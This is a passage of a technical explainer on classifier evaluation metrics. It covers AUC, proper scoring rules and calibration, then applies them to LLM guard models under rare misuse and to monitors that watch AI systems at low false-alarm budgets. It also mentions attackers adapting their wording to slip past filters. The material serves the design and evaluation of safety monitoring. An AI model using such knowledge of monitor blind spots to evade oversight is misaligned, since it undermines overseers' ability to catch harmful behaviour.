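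Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021) stress that users of H don't have to commit to one exact cost ratio. They still have to accept some weighting of the possible ratios, and a weighting centred on equal costs suits few problems with rare positives. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) therefore proposes weights that peak where c equals the prevalence, so that the rarer the positives are, the more a miss costs relative to a false alarm.

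### A reply that does not depend on the classifier

Flach and colleagues accept Hand's algebra but reject the assumption that people always find the best threshold. They point out that users may not know how to find it, and that the best threshold on one dataset may not be the best on the next. Suppose instead that the user picks a case at random and uses its score as the threshold, whatever the costs are, and that all values of c are equally likely. Twice the average cost is then

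2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC) + (π² + (1 − π)²)/2

This average cost also falls linearly as AUC rises, but here the distribution of costs and the rule for choosing thresholds are the same for every classifier. The drawback is that the user makes poor decisions. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, even a perfect ranking has an average cost of 0.25 on this scale.

Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012), in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, extended the idea to other ways of choosing a threshold. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2018), a preprint version of the same analysis, contains the full derivations. In every case all values of c are equally likely:

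| How the user sets the threshold | Twice the average cost |
|---|---|
| At the stated probability c | Brier score |
| So as to flag a share 1 − c of all cases | π(1 − π)(1 − 2AUC) + 1/3 |
| So as to flag a random share of all cases | π(1 − π)(1 − 2AUC) + 1/2 |
| At the best threshold for c | Brier score after ideal recalibration |

The third formula is the one from 2011 in a simpler form. The second rule makes some use of the costs, since it flags more cases when misses are expensive, and this saves exactly 1/6 compared with flagging a random share. Applied to the example, the formulas give these costs:

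| Threshold rule | Honest | Divided by ten | Coarser rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.143 | 0.432 | 0.170 |
| Share 1 − c | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.200 |
| Random share | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.367 |
| Best threshold | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.170 |

The distorted forecaster is much worse than the rival if the doctor believes the stated probabilities, but better under the other three rules. AUC and the Brier score rank these two forecasters differently because they correspond to different assumptions about how the doctor behaves.

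Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show the same reversal with a naive Bayes classifier and a decision tree. The naive Bayes model had the better AUC (0.79 against 0.67) but the worse Brier score (0.33 against 0.24). By default, both kinds of model flag a case when its predicted probability passes 0.5, however serious each kind of error is.

| Threshold rule | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
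| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Stated probability | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Share 1 − c | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The naive Bayes model has the lowest cost in the table, but only if the user ignores its probabilities and relies on its ranking.

Hand's argument shows that a difference in AUC is not a difference in average cost when classifiers are compared over the same set of costs at their best thresholds. The reply shows that AUC can be consistently interpreted as an average cost, but not that anyone should want that average. Someone who knows the costs wouldn't choose a threshold at random, and flagging a share 1 − c of cases ignores prevalence. At c = 0.5, it means flagging half of all cases, even if only one in a thousand is positive.

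Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, reconciles the two sides by writing both metrics as averages of the same quantity, TPR − FPR:

AUC = ½ + average of (TPR − FPR), with every share of cases flagged counting equally

1 − Brier / (π(1 − π)) = average of (TPR − FPR), with every probability threshold counting equally

The second equation holds for calibrated forecasters, who report the true probability at each score. For the honest forecaster, TPR − FPR is 0.533 whether the doctor flags only the top group or the top two. In AUC, each decision has a weight of 1/3 because each group holds a third of the cases, so AUC is 0.5 + 2/3 × 0.533 = 0.856. In the Brier score, each decision has a weight of 0.4 because the probabilities of neighbouring groups are 0.4 apart. The right-hand side is then 0.8 × 0.533 = 0.427, and the Brier score is 0.25 × (1 − 0.427) = 0.143.

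Counting every share equally can favour a model for its performance on decisions that nobody makes. In Baranovski's example, a lender ranks ten applicants, five of whom would repay, and has money for three loans. One model has an AUC of 0.80 and puts two repayers and one defaulter in its top three. The other has an AUC of 0.72, but all of its top three would repay. The first model's AUC is higher because of how it ranks applicants below the top three, who won't get loans.

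### Splitting a score into miscalibration and discrimination

A proper score mixes calibration and discrimination in one number, but an evaluator can separate them. Dimitriadis and colleagues use a method called CORP, which compares three scores on the same cases. The first, S, is the score of the original reports. The second, S_C, is the score after isotonic regression has recalibrated them. The third, S_R, is the score of a constant forecast equal to the observed prevalence. Then

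S = MCB − DSC + UNC

where MCB = S − S_C is miscalibration, DSC = S_R − S_C is discrimination, and UNC = S_R is uncertainty. MCB is what the forecaster loses by stating the wrong numbers. DSC is what its recalibrated reports gain over knowing only the prevalence. UNC measures how hard the cases are to predict and is the same for all forecasters. For the thirty cases, the Brier score splits as follows:

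| Forecaster | Brier score | MCB | DSC | UNC | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.143 | 0 | 0.107 | 0.250 | 0.856 |
| Divided by ten | 0.432 | 0.289 | 0.107 | 0.250 | 0.856 |
| Coarser rival | 0.170 | 0 | 0.080 | 0.250 | 0.767 |
| Constant 0.5 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

Dividing the reported probabilities by ten changes only the miscalibration term (MCB). Log loss can be split the same way. Under log loss, the honest and distorted forecasters both have a discrimination term (DSC) of 0.245, and the distorted forecaster has an MCB of 0.942.

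For the solar flares, Trinity has a higher DSC than the Korean agency (0.052 versus 0.035) but also a higher MCB (0.034 versus 0.007). Its extra miscalibration outweighs its better discrimination, so its Brier score is worse. Without miscalibration, Trinity would score about 0.159 and the Korean agency 0.177. These two scores are somewhat optimistic because CORP fits the recalibration to the same cases it scores, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would usually show a little miscalibration by chance.

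Like AUC, DSC doesn't change when a strictly increasing function transforms the reports, since isotonic regression uses only their order. When Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted the entries to a forecasting contest, AUC was strongly associated with DSC but only weakly with the Brier score. They recommend DSC as an alternative to AUC.

But the two don't always rank models in the same order. For example, two calibrated models might score twenty new cases, ten of them positive. The two-level model assigns a probability of 0.9 to ten cases and 0.1 to the other ten. The three-level model assigns 1 to six cases, 0.5 to eight and 0 to six.

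| Model | AUC | DSC (Brier score) | DSC (log loss) | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level | 0.90 | 0.160 | 0.368 | 0.69 |
| Three-level | 0.92 | 0.150 | 0.416 | 0.60 |

AUC and log loss favour the three-level model, while the Brier score and H favour the two-level one. When a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the two-level model is better because it leads to one of each, while the three-level model leads to four errors whether or not the doctor flags its middle group. When a miss is nineteen times as bad as a false alarm (c = 0.05), the doctor using the two-level model has to flag everyone, which causes ten false alarms. With the three-level model, the doctor can safely clear six people and causes only four. Log loss gives a lot of weight to cases where one error is much worse than the other, and H gives them very little. Which model is better depends on how bad a miss is relative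 to a false alarm, so no single measure of discrimination is correct here.

AUC and DSC also treat bad rankings differently. A model that ranks the thirty cases in exactly the wrong order has an AUC of 0.144, compared with 0.5 for the constant forecast. The model and the constant forecast both have a DSC of zero, because isotonic regression cannot reverse the model's order and replaces its reports with a constant.

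### The AUC of a calibrated classifier

If a classifier is calibrated, its AUC can be calculated from the distribution of its predicted probabilities, without outcome data. Tasche calls this the implied AUC. The share of positive cases with predicted probability p is proportional to p times the share of all cases with that probability. For negative cases, the factor is 1 − p.

Suppose the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The prevalence is then 0.5, and the density of p is 2p among positives and 2(1 − p) among negatives. A random negative case has a probability below p with chance 2p − p², so

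AUC = ∫₀¹ 2p(2p − p²) dp = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6

A forecaster who knows every true probability in this population has an AUC of only 0.833. The threshold-choice formulas provide a check on this figure. Because the reports are evenly spread, flagging everyone above c flags a share 1 − c of the population, so the Brier score should be 0.25 × (1 − 5/3) + 1/3 = 1/6. Calculating it directly as the average of p(1 − p) also gives 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

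The same reasoning works for any distribution. Let p and p′ be the probabilities of two cases drawn independently. For a calibrated classifier,

AUC = ½ + E|p − p′| / (4π(1 − π))

Brier score = π(1 − π) − ½ E(p − p′)²

A calibrated classifier gets a better AUC and Brier score when its probabilities are more spread out. AUC uses the average absolute difference between two probabilities, while the Brier score uses the average squared difference, which gives large gaps more weight. In the last example, the average absolute difference is larger for the three-level model (0.42 versus 0.40), but half the average squared difference is larger for the two-level model (0.16 versus 0.15).

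Comparing the implied AUC with the actual AUC can expose miscalibration. The reports of 0.09, 0.05 and 0.01 have a mean of 0.05 and an implied AUC of 0.687. Their actual AUC is 0.856, so they can't be calibrated. Equal AUCs don't prove calibration, however, because miscalibrated reports can have the right implied AUC by coincidence. If the three groups contained eight, seven and no positives, reports of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would be wrong for every group, yet the actual and implied AUC would both be 0.856.

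### Good log loss guarantees good AUC, but not the reverse

The true probabilities give the best possible log loss and also the best possible population AUC. A classifier whose log loss is close to the best possible must therefore have probabilities close to the true ones, and these can't rank the cases very badly. Agarwal (2012), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*, turns this into a precise guarantee. Call the gap between a classifier's result and the best possible one its regret. Then

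AUC regret ≤ √(log loss regret) / (√2 × π(1 − π))

The proof has three steps. First, putting two cases in the wrong order costs AUC in proportion to the difference between their true probabilities. Second, a forecaster can reverse two cases only if its errors on them add up to at least that difference, so

AUC regret ≤ E|p − η| / (π(1 − π))

where p is the reported and η the true probability. Third, an error of p − η adds at least 2(p − η)² to the expected log loss, so a small log loss regret means that the average error is small too. For the Brier score, an error adds exactly (p − η)², and the bound becomes √(Brier regret) / (π(1 − π)).

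With equal numbers of positives and negatives, a log loss regret of 0.0001 guarantees an AUC within 0.03 of the best possible. The guarantee is much weaker when positives are rare, because π(1 − π) is then small. Guaranteeing an AUC within 0.05 of the best requires a log loss regret below about 0.0003 at a prevalence of 50%, but below about 0.0000005 at 1%.

The bound is loose, but that only partly explains its weakness at low prevalence. Suppose half the cases have a true probability of 0.02 and the other half have a true probability of 0. A forecaster who reports 0.01 for every case has a log loss of 0.056, compared with 0.049 for the true probabilities. The regret is only 0.007, but the AUC is 0.50 instead of 0.75. With balanced classes, the bound would rule out such a large drop in AUC at the same regret.

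Agarwal also describes an earlier bound by Wojciech Kotłowski and colleagues that avoids this problem. It uses a balanced log loss, which gives positives and negatives equal total weight, and limits AUC regret to twice the square root of the balanced regret, whatever the prevalence. But a model trained on this loss learns the probabilities for a population in which half the cases are positive, so they need correcting before they can be used as risks.

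A low AUC regret does not guarantee a low log loss regret. The forecaster who divides the honest reports by ten has an AUC regret of zero and a log loss regret of 0.942. Dividing by larger numbers increases the log loss without limit but leaves the AUC unchanged. Agarwal's bound also does not imply that, of two imperfect models, the one with the lower log loss has the higher AUC. For example, the coarser rival has a lower log loss than the distorted forecaster but also a lower AUC.

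## Are misuse filters calibrated, and what happens when misuse is rare?

When a misuse filter is itself a language model, researchers call it a guard model, or guard. Tests since 2024 have found that guards' probabilities are often inaccurate, even though guards usually learn by minimizing log loss, which is strictly proper. Even a guard that is calibrated on a test set, where perhaps half the requests are harmful, will greatly overstate the risk in ordinary traffic if misuse there is rare.

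### How a guard produces a probability

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a raw score, z, and converts these scores into probabilities. To get a probability of harm from a guard, an evaluator gives it the text to judge and compares the raw scores of two tokens, such as "safe" and "unsafe":

P(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 5 gives 0.993.

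This formula doesn't guarantee that the result matches observed frequencies. Averaged over the whole population, log loss is lowest when the guard gives the true probabilities, but a guard learns from a finite set of examples, and a large model can get nearly all of them right. After that, it can keep lowering its training loss by widening the gaps. A correct answer has a log loss of 0.018 with a gap of 4 and 0.0003 with a gap of 8, but a wrong answer on a new request with a gap of 8 has a log loss of about 8.

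*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) argues that learning to predict a single word also encourages guards to take shortcuts. When guards were shown test prompts a tenth at a time, their estimated probability of harm often jumped from low to nearly certain as soon as a suspicious-looking phrase appeared, even when the prompt was harmless.

Some guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. This can make their probabilities even more extreme, because the verdict usually follows directly from that reasoning. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found that 99.8% of one such guard's scores were practically 0 or 1. Recalibration can't separate cases that have the same score.

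### How large are the errors?

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) published the first broad study, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They tested nine guards on twelve public benchmarks and calculated ECE from each guard's confidence in its chosen label. The six guards that could judge prompts had average ECEs from 0.144 for WildGuard to 0.285 for the original Llama-Guard. All nine could judge responses, with averages from 0.114 to 0.280.

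The filters erred mostly toward overconfidence. Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence. The error depended heavily on the data. WildGuard's ECE was 0.044 on one set of prompts and 0.338 on another. When it judged answers to adversarial prompts, its ECE ranged from 0.092 to 0.373 depending on which chatbot had written the answers.

A filter can classify well and still be poorly calibrated. On adversarial prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 92.8% but an ECE of 0.349. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the answers were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the share of wrong answers. If both figures describe the same predictions, overconfidence accounts for at most 0.134 of the ECE, so WildGuard must also have been underconfident about many prompts that it classified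 correctly.

### What can recalibration repair?

Liu and colleagues tried several repairs that don't require retraining. Temperature scaling divides the gap between the two raw scores by a number T, chosen to minimize log loss on labelled data. With T = 2, a gap of 5 becomes 2.5 and the probability drops from 0.993 to 0.924. A probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5, so no decision at that threshold changes.

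Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. It runs the guard model on an input with no content, such as a single space, and treats any difference between the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" as bias. Llama-Guard3 gives a single space a 0.905 probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 0.905 / 0.095 = 9.5 for every prompt. This raises a 0.30 probability of harm to 0.80.

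The table shows the average ECE for four of the guards before and after these repairs. MD-Judge only judges responses.

| Guard | Prompts: original | Temperature | Contextual | Responses: original | Temperature | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 0.285 | 0.263 | 0.258 | 0.227 | 0.194 | 0.191 |
| Llama-Guard3 | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.240 | 0.220 | 0.306 |
| WildGuard | 0.144 | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.188 | 0.183 | 0.208 |
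| MD-Judge | – | – | – | 0.114 | 0.145 | 0.333 |

Temperature scaling lowered the average ECE on responses for eight of the nine guards, but never by more than 0.034. Contextual calibration helped five of the six guards on prompts and made seven of the nine worse on responses. It probably failed with WildGuard because it treats a correct answer as bias. WildGuard gives a blank prompt, which is harmless, a 0.995 probability of being safe, and correcting for this multiplies the odds of harm by about 200 for every prompt.

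The small gains from temperature scaling may be due to the data, since the researchers fitted each guard's temperature on one small benchmark and applied it to all the others. Temperature scaling worked much better when the fitting and test data came from the same source. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, pooled items from seven benchmarks, fitted one temperature for each of six general-purpose language models on half the items, and tested it on the other half. ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so all six models had been overconfident. In Na's study, one temperature reduced ECE from 0.043 to 0.015 for a guard that gives its verdict without reasoning.

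Like Platt scaling, both repairs keep the probabilities in the same order, so neither changes a guard's AUC.

### Calibration and knowing which answers are wrong

Hu also asked whether the models' confidence helps decide which items a human should review. If a human takes over the half of the items the model is least confident about, the error rate on the other half should fall. Unlike AUC, this tests whether the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

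OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five models in the main ranking, 0.127 compared with 0.168 for Gemma-2-9B, but its confidence was less useful for choosing which items to send to human review. When humans reviewed the half of items each model was least confident about, OLMo's error rate on the rest was still 24.7%, while Gemma's fell from 17.3% to 8.4%. OLMo called most items safe and missed 54% of the harmful ones. Temperature scaling can't lower the error rate that remains after review, because it keeps the items in the same order of confidence.

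Hu ran four dedicated guards on the same items. On benchmarks that didn't overlap with the guards' training data, their average ECE was 0.13, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models. The guards also raised fewer false alarms, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses were outside its intended scope.

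### Are newer guards better?

Lek and colleagues compared thirteen guards, including their own, LLaDA-Guard. LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words in a text and measures how well a language model can restore them, first assuming the text is unsafe and then assuming it is safe. The probability of harm depends on which assumption leads to the better restoration. AUPRC in the table is the area under the precision-recall curve, a ranking metric nearly the same as average precision.

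| Guard | AUPRC | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.941 | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.483 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.927 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.479 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.927 | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.326 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.873 | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.474 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.841 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.687 |

Someone choosing by AUPRC would pick Qwen3Guard, which has the worst ECE in the table. Llama Guard 3 has a much lower AUPRC but does slightly better than Qwen3Guard on the other three measures. This comparison is slightly unfair to Qwen3Guard because those three averages include a seventh dataset of only harmless prompts, on which it raises many false alarms. Without that dataset, its average ECE is 0.122, still worse than Llama Guard 3's 0.098 and LLaDA-Guard's 0.077. Llama Guard 4's very high log loss suggests that it assigned extremely high confidence to some wrong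 answers.

A guard's calibration can get much worse when the same kind of harm appears in an unfamiliar format. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested guards on records of AI agents using tools and on tasks where the guard has to apply a policy it is given. All six public guards whose calibration they could measure had an ECE above 0.30 on at least one of the three benchmarks in these formats. The smallest Qwen3Guard had an ECE below 0.10 on ordinary prompts and responses, but between 0.39 and 0.50 on the new formats. Badly scaled probabilities don't explain most of this error, since the guard's F1 score was below 10% on two of the three benchmarks.

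Pham and colleagues then trained that guard on 1,000 cases, each rewritten in several formats, and penalized it when its confidence on one version exceeded the probability it gave the correct label on the others. ECE on the three benchmarks fell to between 0.06 and 0.10. When trained without the penalty, the guard had almost the same F1 scores, but its ECE was between 0.25 and 0.38, and temperature scaling lowered it only to between 0.12 and 0.22.

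ECE values from different studies are hard to compare. Pham and colleagues report an ECE of 0.045 for the smallest Qwen3Guard on the OpenAI moderation benchmark, while Lek and colleagues report 0.288 for the same model and benchmark. Lek and colleagues used the guard's "strict" mode, which counts borderline content as unsafe, and this may account for much of the difference.

*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard on estimated probabilities instead of safe and unsafe labels. The guard uses the first few tokens of a chatbot's answer to estimate the chance that the full answer will be harmful. To create each training target, the researchers had the chatbot finish the answer 16 times and counted how many versions a judge model rated as unsafe. The guard's average Brier score was 79.6% lower than that of the best existing method, and its ECE was 71.9% lower. But the test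 used the same kind of target as the training, while many rival guards were built to judge existing text. The result supports training on probabilities where developers can estimate them, but it doesn't show how well calibrated the guard would be on finished answers.

### When one request in 10,000 is harmful

Hu's test set is half harmful by design, and LLaDA-Guard's formula assumes that half of all texts are harmful. If a guard is calibrated on such data, its probabilities need correcting before anyone uses them on traffic with less misuse. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a request with score s is harmful are

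odds of harm = [P(s | harmful) / P(s | harmless)] × π / (1 − π)

where π is the prevalence. Suppose the prevalence changes to π′ but harmful requests still get the same range of scores as before, and so do harmless ones. The fraction in square brackets then stays the same, so

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

If a guard is calibrated on a test set where half the requests are harmful, a request it scores at 0.9 has odds of harm of 9 to 1. If one request in 10,000 is harmful instead, the prevalence odds fall from 1 to 1/9,999. The odds of harm for that request then fall from 9 to 9/9,999, which is a probability of about 0.09%.

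| Score on half-harmful data | Probability of harm when 1 in 10,000 is harmful |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 0.98% |
| 0.999 | 9.1% |
| 0.9999 | 50% |

Temperature scaling can't make this correction, because it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. Contextual calibration does multiply the odds by a constant, but it gets the constant from a blank input, which contains no information about how common misuse is.

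The correction also magnifies small errors near the top of the scale. If a guard outputs 0.999 when the true probability on the test set is 0.99, the error of 0.009 barely affects ECE. After the correction, the guard's estimate is 9.1% when it should be 0.98%. Checking scores this high takes a lot of data. Even if each of Hu's roughly 1,400 items had a true 0.999 chance of being harmful, we would expect only one or two harmless items.

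Suppose a filter only flags or passes each request, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. The table shows what it would do with a million requests.

| | Half are harmful | 1 in 10,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 500,000 | 100 |
| Harmful requests caught | 450,000 | 90 |
| False alarms | 5,000 | 9,999 |
| Precision | 98.9% | 0.89% |
| Average precision | 0.940 | 0.008 |
| AUC | 0.945 | 0.945 |

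The AUC is the same in both columns because it compares a random harmful request with a random harmless one, however many there are of each. Average precision also uses only the ranking of the scores, but it falls by 99% because precision depends on prevalence. We therefore can't infer much about a guard's precision in use from its AUPRC on a benchmark with many harmful items.

If the filter kept the probabilities that were right for the half-harmful data, it would assign 0.989 to each flagged request and 0.092 to each other request. Over the million requests in the second column, these probabilities add up to about 100,800 expected harmful requests, but only 100 are actually harmful.

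ECE changes with prevalence too. When almost every request is harmless, a guard's ECE is practically the same as its ECE on harmless requests alone. Hu reports both figures:

| Model | ECE on all items, half of them harmful | ECE on harmless items only |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 0.063 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 0.139 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 0.264 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 0.730 |

Gemma is better calibrated than Qwen on the mixed items but worse on the harmless ones. OLMo misses more than half of the harmful items but still looks best in both columns, because these misses barely affect ECE when harmful items are rare. Whether its few false alarms make up for so many misses depends on how bad each kind of error is.

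### What the correction assumes

The correction assumes label shift, which means that the proportion of harmful requests can change but the mix of requests within each class stays the same. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) argues that this assumption is often reasonable in medicine, where a disease produces similar symptoms whether it is common or rare. It is less plausible for misuse, because people can change how they write their requests.

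The kind of harm affects how much a guard catches. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports a test in which Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of one collection of violations but only 54% of another, made up of attempts to hijack AI agents. The false alarm rates were similar, at 9% and 10%. If misuse shifted from the first kind to the second, the share that the guard misses could roughly triple even if misuse became no more common.

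Attackers who adapt cause a more systematic change. Suppose they learn which wordings the filter flags, and TPR drops from 90% to 40%. If 100 in a million requests are still harmful, 0.40% of flagged requests are harmful, rather than the 0.89% that the correction gives. The filter passes 60 harmful requests instead of the predicted 10. The corrected probabilities are now too high for flagged requests and too low for the rest. AUC also falls, from 0.945 to 0.695, but only an evaluation that includes the new attacks would show this.

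Harmless traffic can also change, for example when a new group of customers, such as nurses asking about overdoses, writes many requests that look dangerous. In the tests by Lek and colleagues, WildGuard flagged 23% of the harmless prompts in a dataset of questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a mosquito. In another set of harmless prompts, each containing one word typical of attacks, it flagged under 1%. When misuse is rare, even a small rise in the FPR can add many false alarms. If the FPR in the example rises from 1% to 3%, the filter raises about 30,000 false alarms instead of 10,000, and the old threshold is no longer suitable.

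Even if the assumption holds, the developer has to know the new prevalence. One way to estimate it is from the share of requests that the filter flags:

π′ = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, the filter flags 1.0089% of requests, which gives the correct estimate that 0.01% of requests are harmful. But if the developer believes the FPR is 0.99% when it is really 1%, the estimate is 0.021%, about twice the true figure. When harmful requests are this rare, nearly all flags are false alarms, and a tiny error in the FPR can be as large as the share of requests that are harmful. Labelling a random sample avoids this problem, but a sample of 10,000 requests would contain only one harmful request on average.

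### Is AUC's stability a strength or a blind spot?

If the mix of requests within each class stays the same, a filter's AUC on a balanced test set is also its AUC on real traffic. Researchers can therefore compare filters using a few hundred harmful and a few hundred harmless requests, instead of collecting millions of requests to find enough misuse. Accuracy, however, depends on how common misuse is. A filter that never flags anything is 50% accurate on a balanced test set, but 99.99% accurate on traffic where one request in 10,000 is harmful.

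Flores and colleagues support this view with a theorem. For a calibrated classifier, AUC equals its average accuracy over a range of prevalences, provided that someone corrects its probabilities for each prevalence and flags every case above 0.5. To choose the prevalences, draw a score t at random from a version of the data in which half the cases are positive, and use a prevalence of 1 − t. (The formula in the paper has an extra factor of ½, which must be a slip, since it would give a perfect classifier an AUC of 0.5.)

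In the example of thirty cases, the honest forecaster's scores are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, so the prevalences are 10%, 50% and 90%. The corresponding accuracies are 0.900, 0.767 and 0.900, which average to the AUC of 0.856. In this sense, AUC rewards a classifier for working well at several prevalences, whereas ordinary accuracy measures performance at only one.

However, the same theorem shows why AUC can mislead. The classifier's own scores determine the prevalences, so the user can't choose them. For the coarser classifier, which reports 0.7 for the top two groups and 0.1 for the bottom one, they are 30%, 30% and 90%. The two AUCs therefore average accuracy over different sets of prevalences, which resembles Hand's objection that AUC uses different misclassification costs for different classifiers. A filter's developer may also care about a prevalence of 0.01%, far from any of these. Flores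 and colleagues propose letting users set the lowest and highest prevalence they expect and averaging performance only over that range.

The theorem also assumes that the probabilities are calibrated. If they aren't, AUC describes how well the classifier could do after an ideal recalibration. Flores and colleagues give an example from a public sample of intensive care records, in which a standard risk score predicts whether patients will die in hospital. AUC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for white patients, but the predicted risks were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for white patients. The sample is too small to show whether this pattern holds more widely.

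## Why can a monitor with a high AUC miss most cases at its alarm threshold?

A monitor is a classifier that watches an AI system's text, actions or internal activations and raises an alarm at signs of trouble. When trouble is rare, nearly all alarms are false unless the false positive rate (FPR) is very low. Operators therefore often set the highest FPR they will accept, called a false-alarm budget, and choose a threshold that meets it. A high AUC does not guarantee the monitor will catch many cases at that threshold.

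Two hypothetical monitors, A and B, each have an ROC curve made of two straight segments. Monitor A's curve runs from the origin to an FPR of 5% and a TPR of 90%, then to the top right corner. Monitor B's curve runs from the origin to an FPR of 0.1% and a TPR of 60%, then to the same corner.

| Monitor | AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.925 | 1.8% | 18% | 90% |
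| B | 0.80 | 60% | 60% | 62% |

With an FPR budget of 0.1%, monitor B catches 60 of every 100 harmful cases and monitor A catches about two, although A has a much higher AUC. The first segment of A's ROC curve is a straight line from the origin to a TPR of 90% at an FPR of 5%. An FPR of 0.1% is a fiftieth of the way along that line, so A's TPR there is a fiftieth of 90%, or 1.8%. The two monitors' curves cross at an FPR of 3.4%, and above that A catches more.

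AUC is the equally weighted average of TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 1, so FPRs up to 0.1% make up only a thousandth of it. B's lead at FPRs below 3.4% adds 0.01 to its AUC, while A's lead at higher FPRs adds 0.135. Almost all of A's lead comes from FPRs above 5%, where a monitor raises an alarm on more than one in twenty harmless cases. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* reports the same objection to AUC in medicine, where the average includes false-alarm rates of little clinical relevance. A monitor that catches no cases at FPRs below 1% and all of them at higher FPRs has an AUC of 0.99.

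AUC measures how often a harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. To raise an alarm at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a harmful case has to score above 999 of every 1,000 harmless cases, which is much harder.

Real detectors with similar AUCs can also differ a lot at low FPRs. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) tested detectors that look for harmful intent in the internal activations of 12 language models. All the detectors trained on labelled examples had an AUC above 0.96, but their TPR at an FPR of 1% varied by up to 34 percentage points from one model to another.

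### Why recalibration cannot help

Monitor A ranks the highest-scoring cases poorly, and it would still do so if its probabilities were perfectly calibrated. Suppose half the cases in a test set are harmful. A gives a probability of 0.947 to its top group, which contains 90% of the harmful cases and 5% of the harmless ones, and 0.095 to all the others. These probabilities match the observed frequencies. A's Brier score is 0.069, compared with 0.143 for a calibrated version of B, and its log loss is 0.26, compared with 0.42. On this test set, an evaluator who replaced AUC with either proper scoring rule would still choose A.

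But A gives every case in its top group the same probability, so an operator with a budget of 0.1% can flag only a random 2% of that group, which catches 1.8% of the harmful cases. Recalibration can't improve this. A strictly increasing function doesn't change the ROC curve, and isotonic regression can only straighten dents in the curve, but A's curve has none. To catch more cases within the budget, the operator needs a monitor that separates the harmful cases in A's top group from the harmless ones.

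### Partial AUC

To find such a monitor, an evaluator can average TPR only over FPRs that an operator might accept. This average is the partial AUC, which Narasimhan and Agarwal (2016), in *Support Vector Algorithms for Optimizing the Partial Area Under the ROC Curve*, define for FPRs between α and β as

pAUC(α, β) = 1/(β − α) × ∫ TPR(u) du, with u running from α to β

They give a small example in which two scoring methods rank four positive and five negative cases. From highest to lowest score, the orders are:

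- first method: + − − + + + − − −
- second method: + + − − − − + + −

The first method ranks 14 of the 20 pairs correctly and the second ranks 12, so their AUCs are 0.70 and 0.60. The partial AUC for FPRs between 10% and 20% depends only on the share of positives that score above the highest-scoring negative. That share is one of four for the first method and two of four for the second, so their partial AUCs are 0.25 and 0.50.

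For monitors A and B, the choice of range decides which one wins:

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.925 | 0.80 |
| Partial AUC, FPR 0 to 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Partial AUC, FPR 0 to 1% | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Partial AUC, FPR 0 to 5% | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Partial AUC, FPR 0 to 10% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Log-scaled AUC, FPR 0.1% to 10% | 0.33 | 0.61 |

A scores higher over the FPR range from 0 to 10% because half of that range lies above 5%, where A is far ahead. The log-scaled AUC in the last row covers nearly the same range but gives equal weight to each tenfold increase in FPR, so 0.1% to 1% counts as much as 1% to 10%. Anthropic uses this measure for its own monitors. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) uses ordinary AUC by default and log-scaled AUC for very strong classifiers.

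The log-scaled AUC also has a statistical advantage over TPR at one fixed FPR. If a test set has 1,000 harmless cases, a single case sets the threshold for an FPR of 0.1%, and a different sample could change that threshold a lot. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) gives this reason for preferring the log-scaled AUC. But an operator can't tell from an average over many FPRs which threshold to use or how many cases it will catch.

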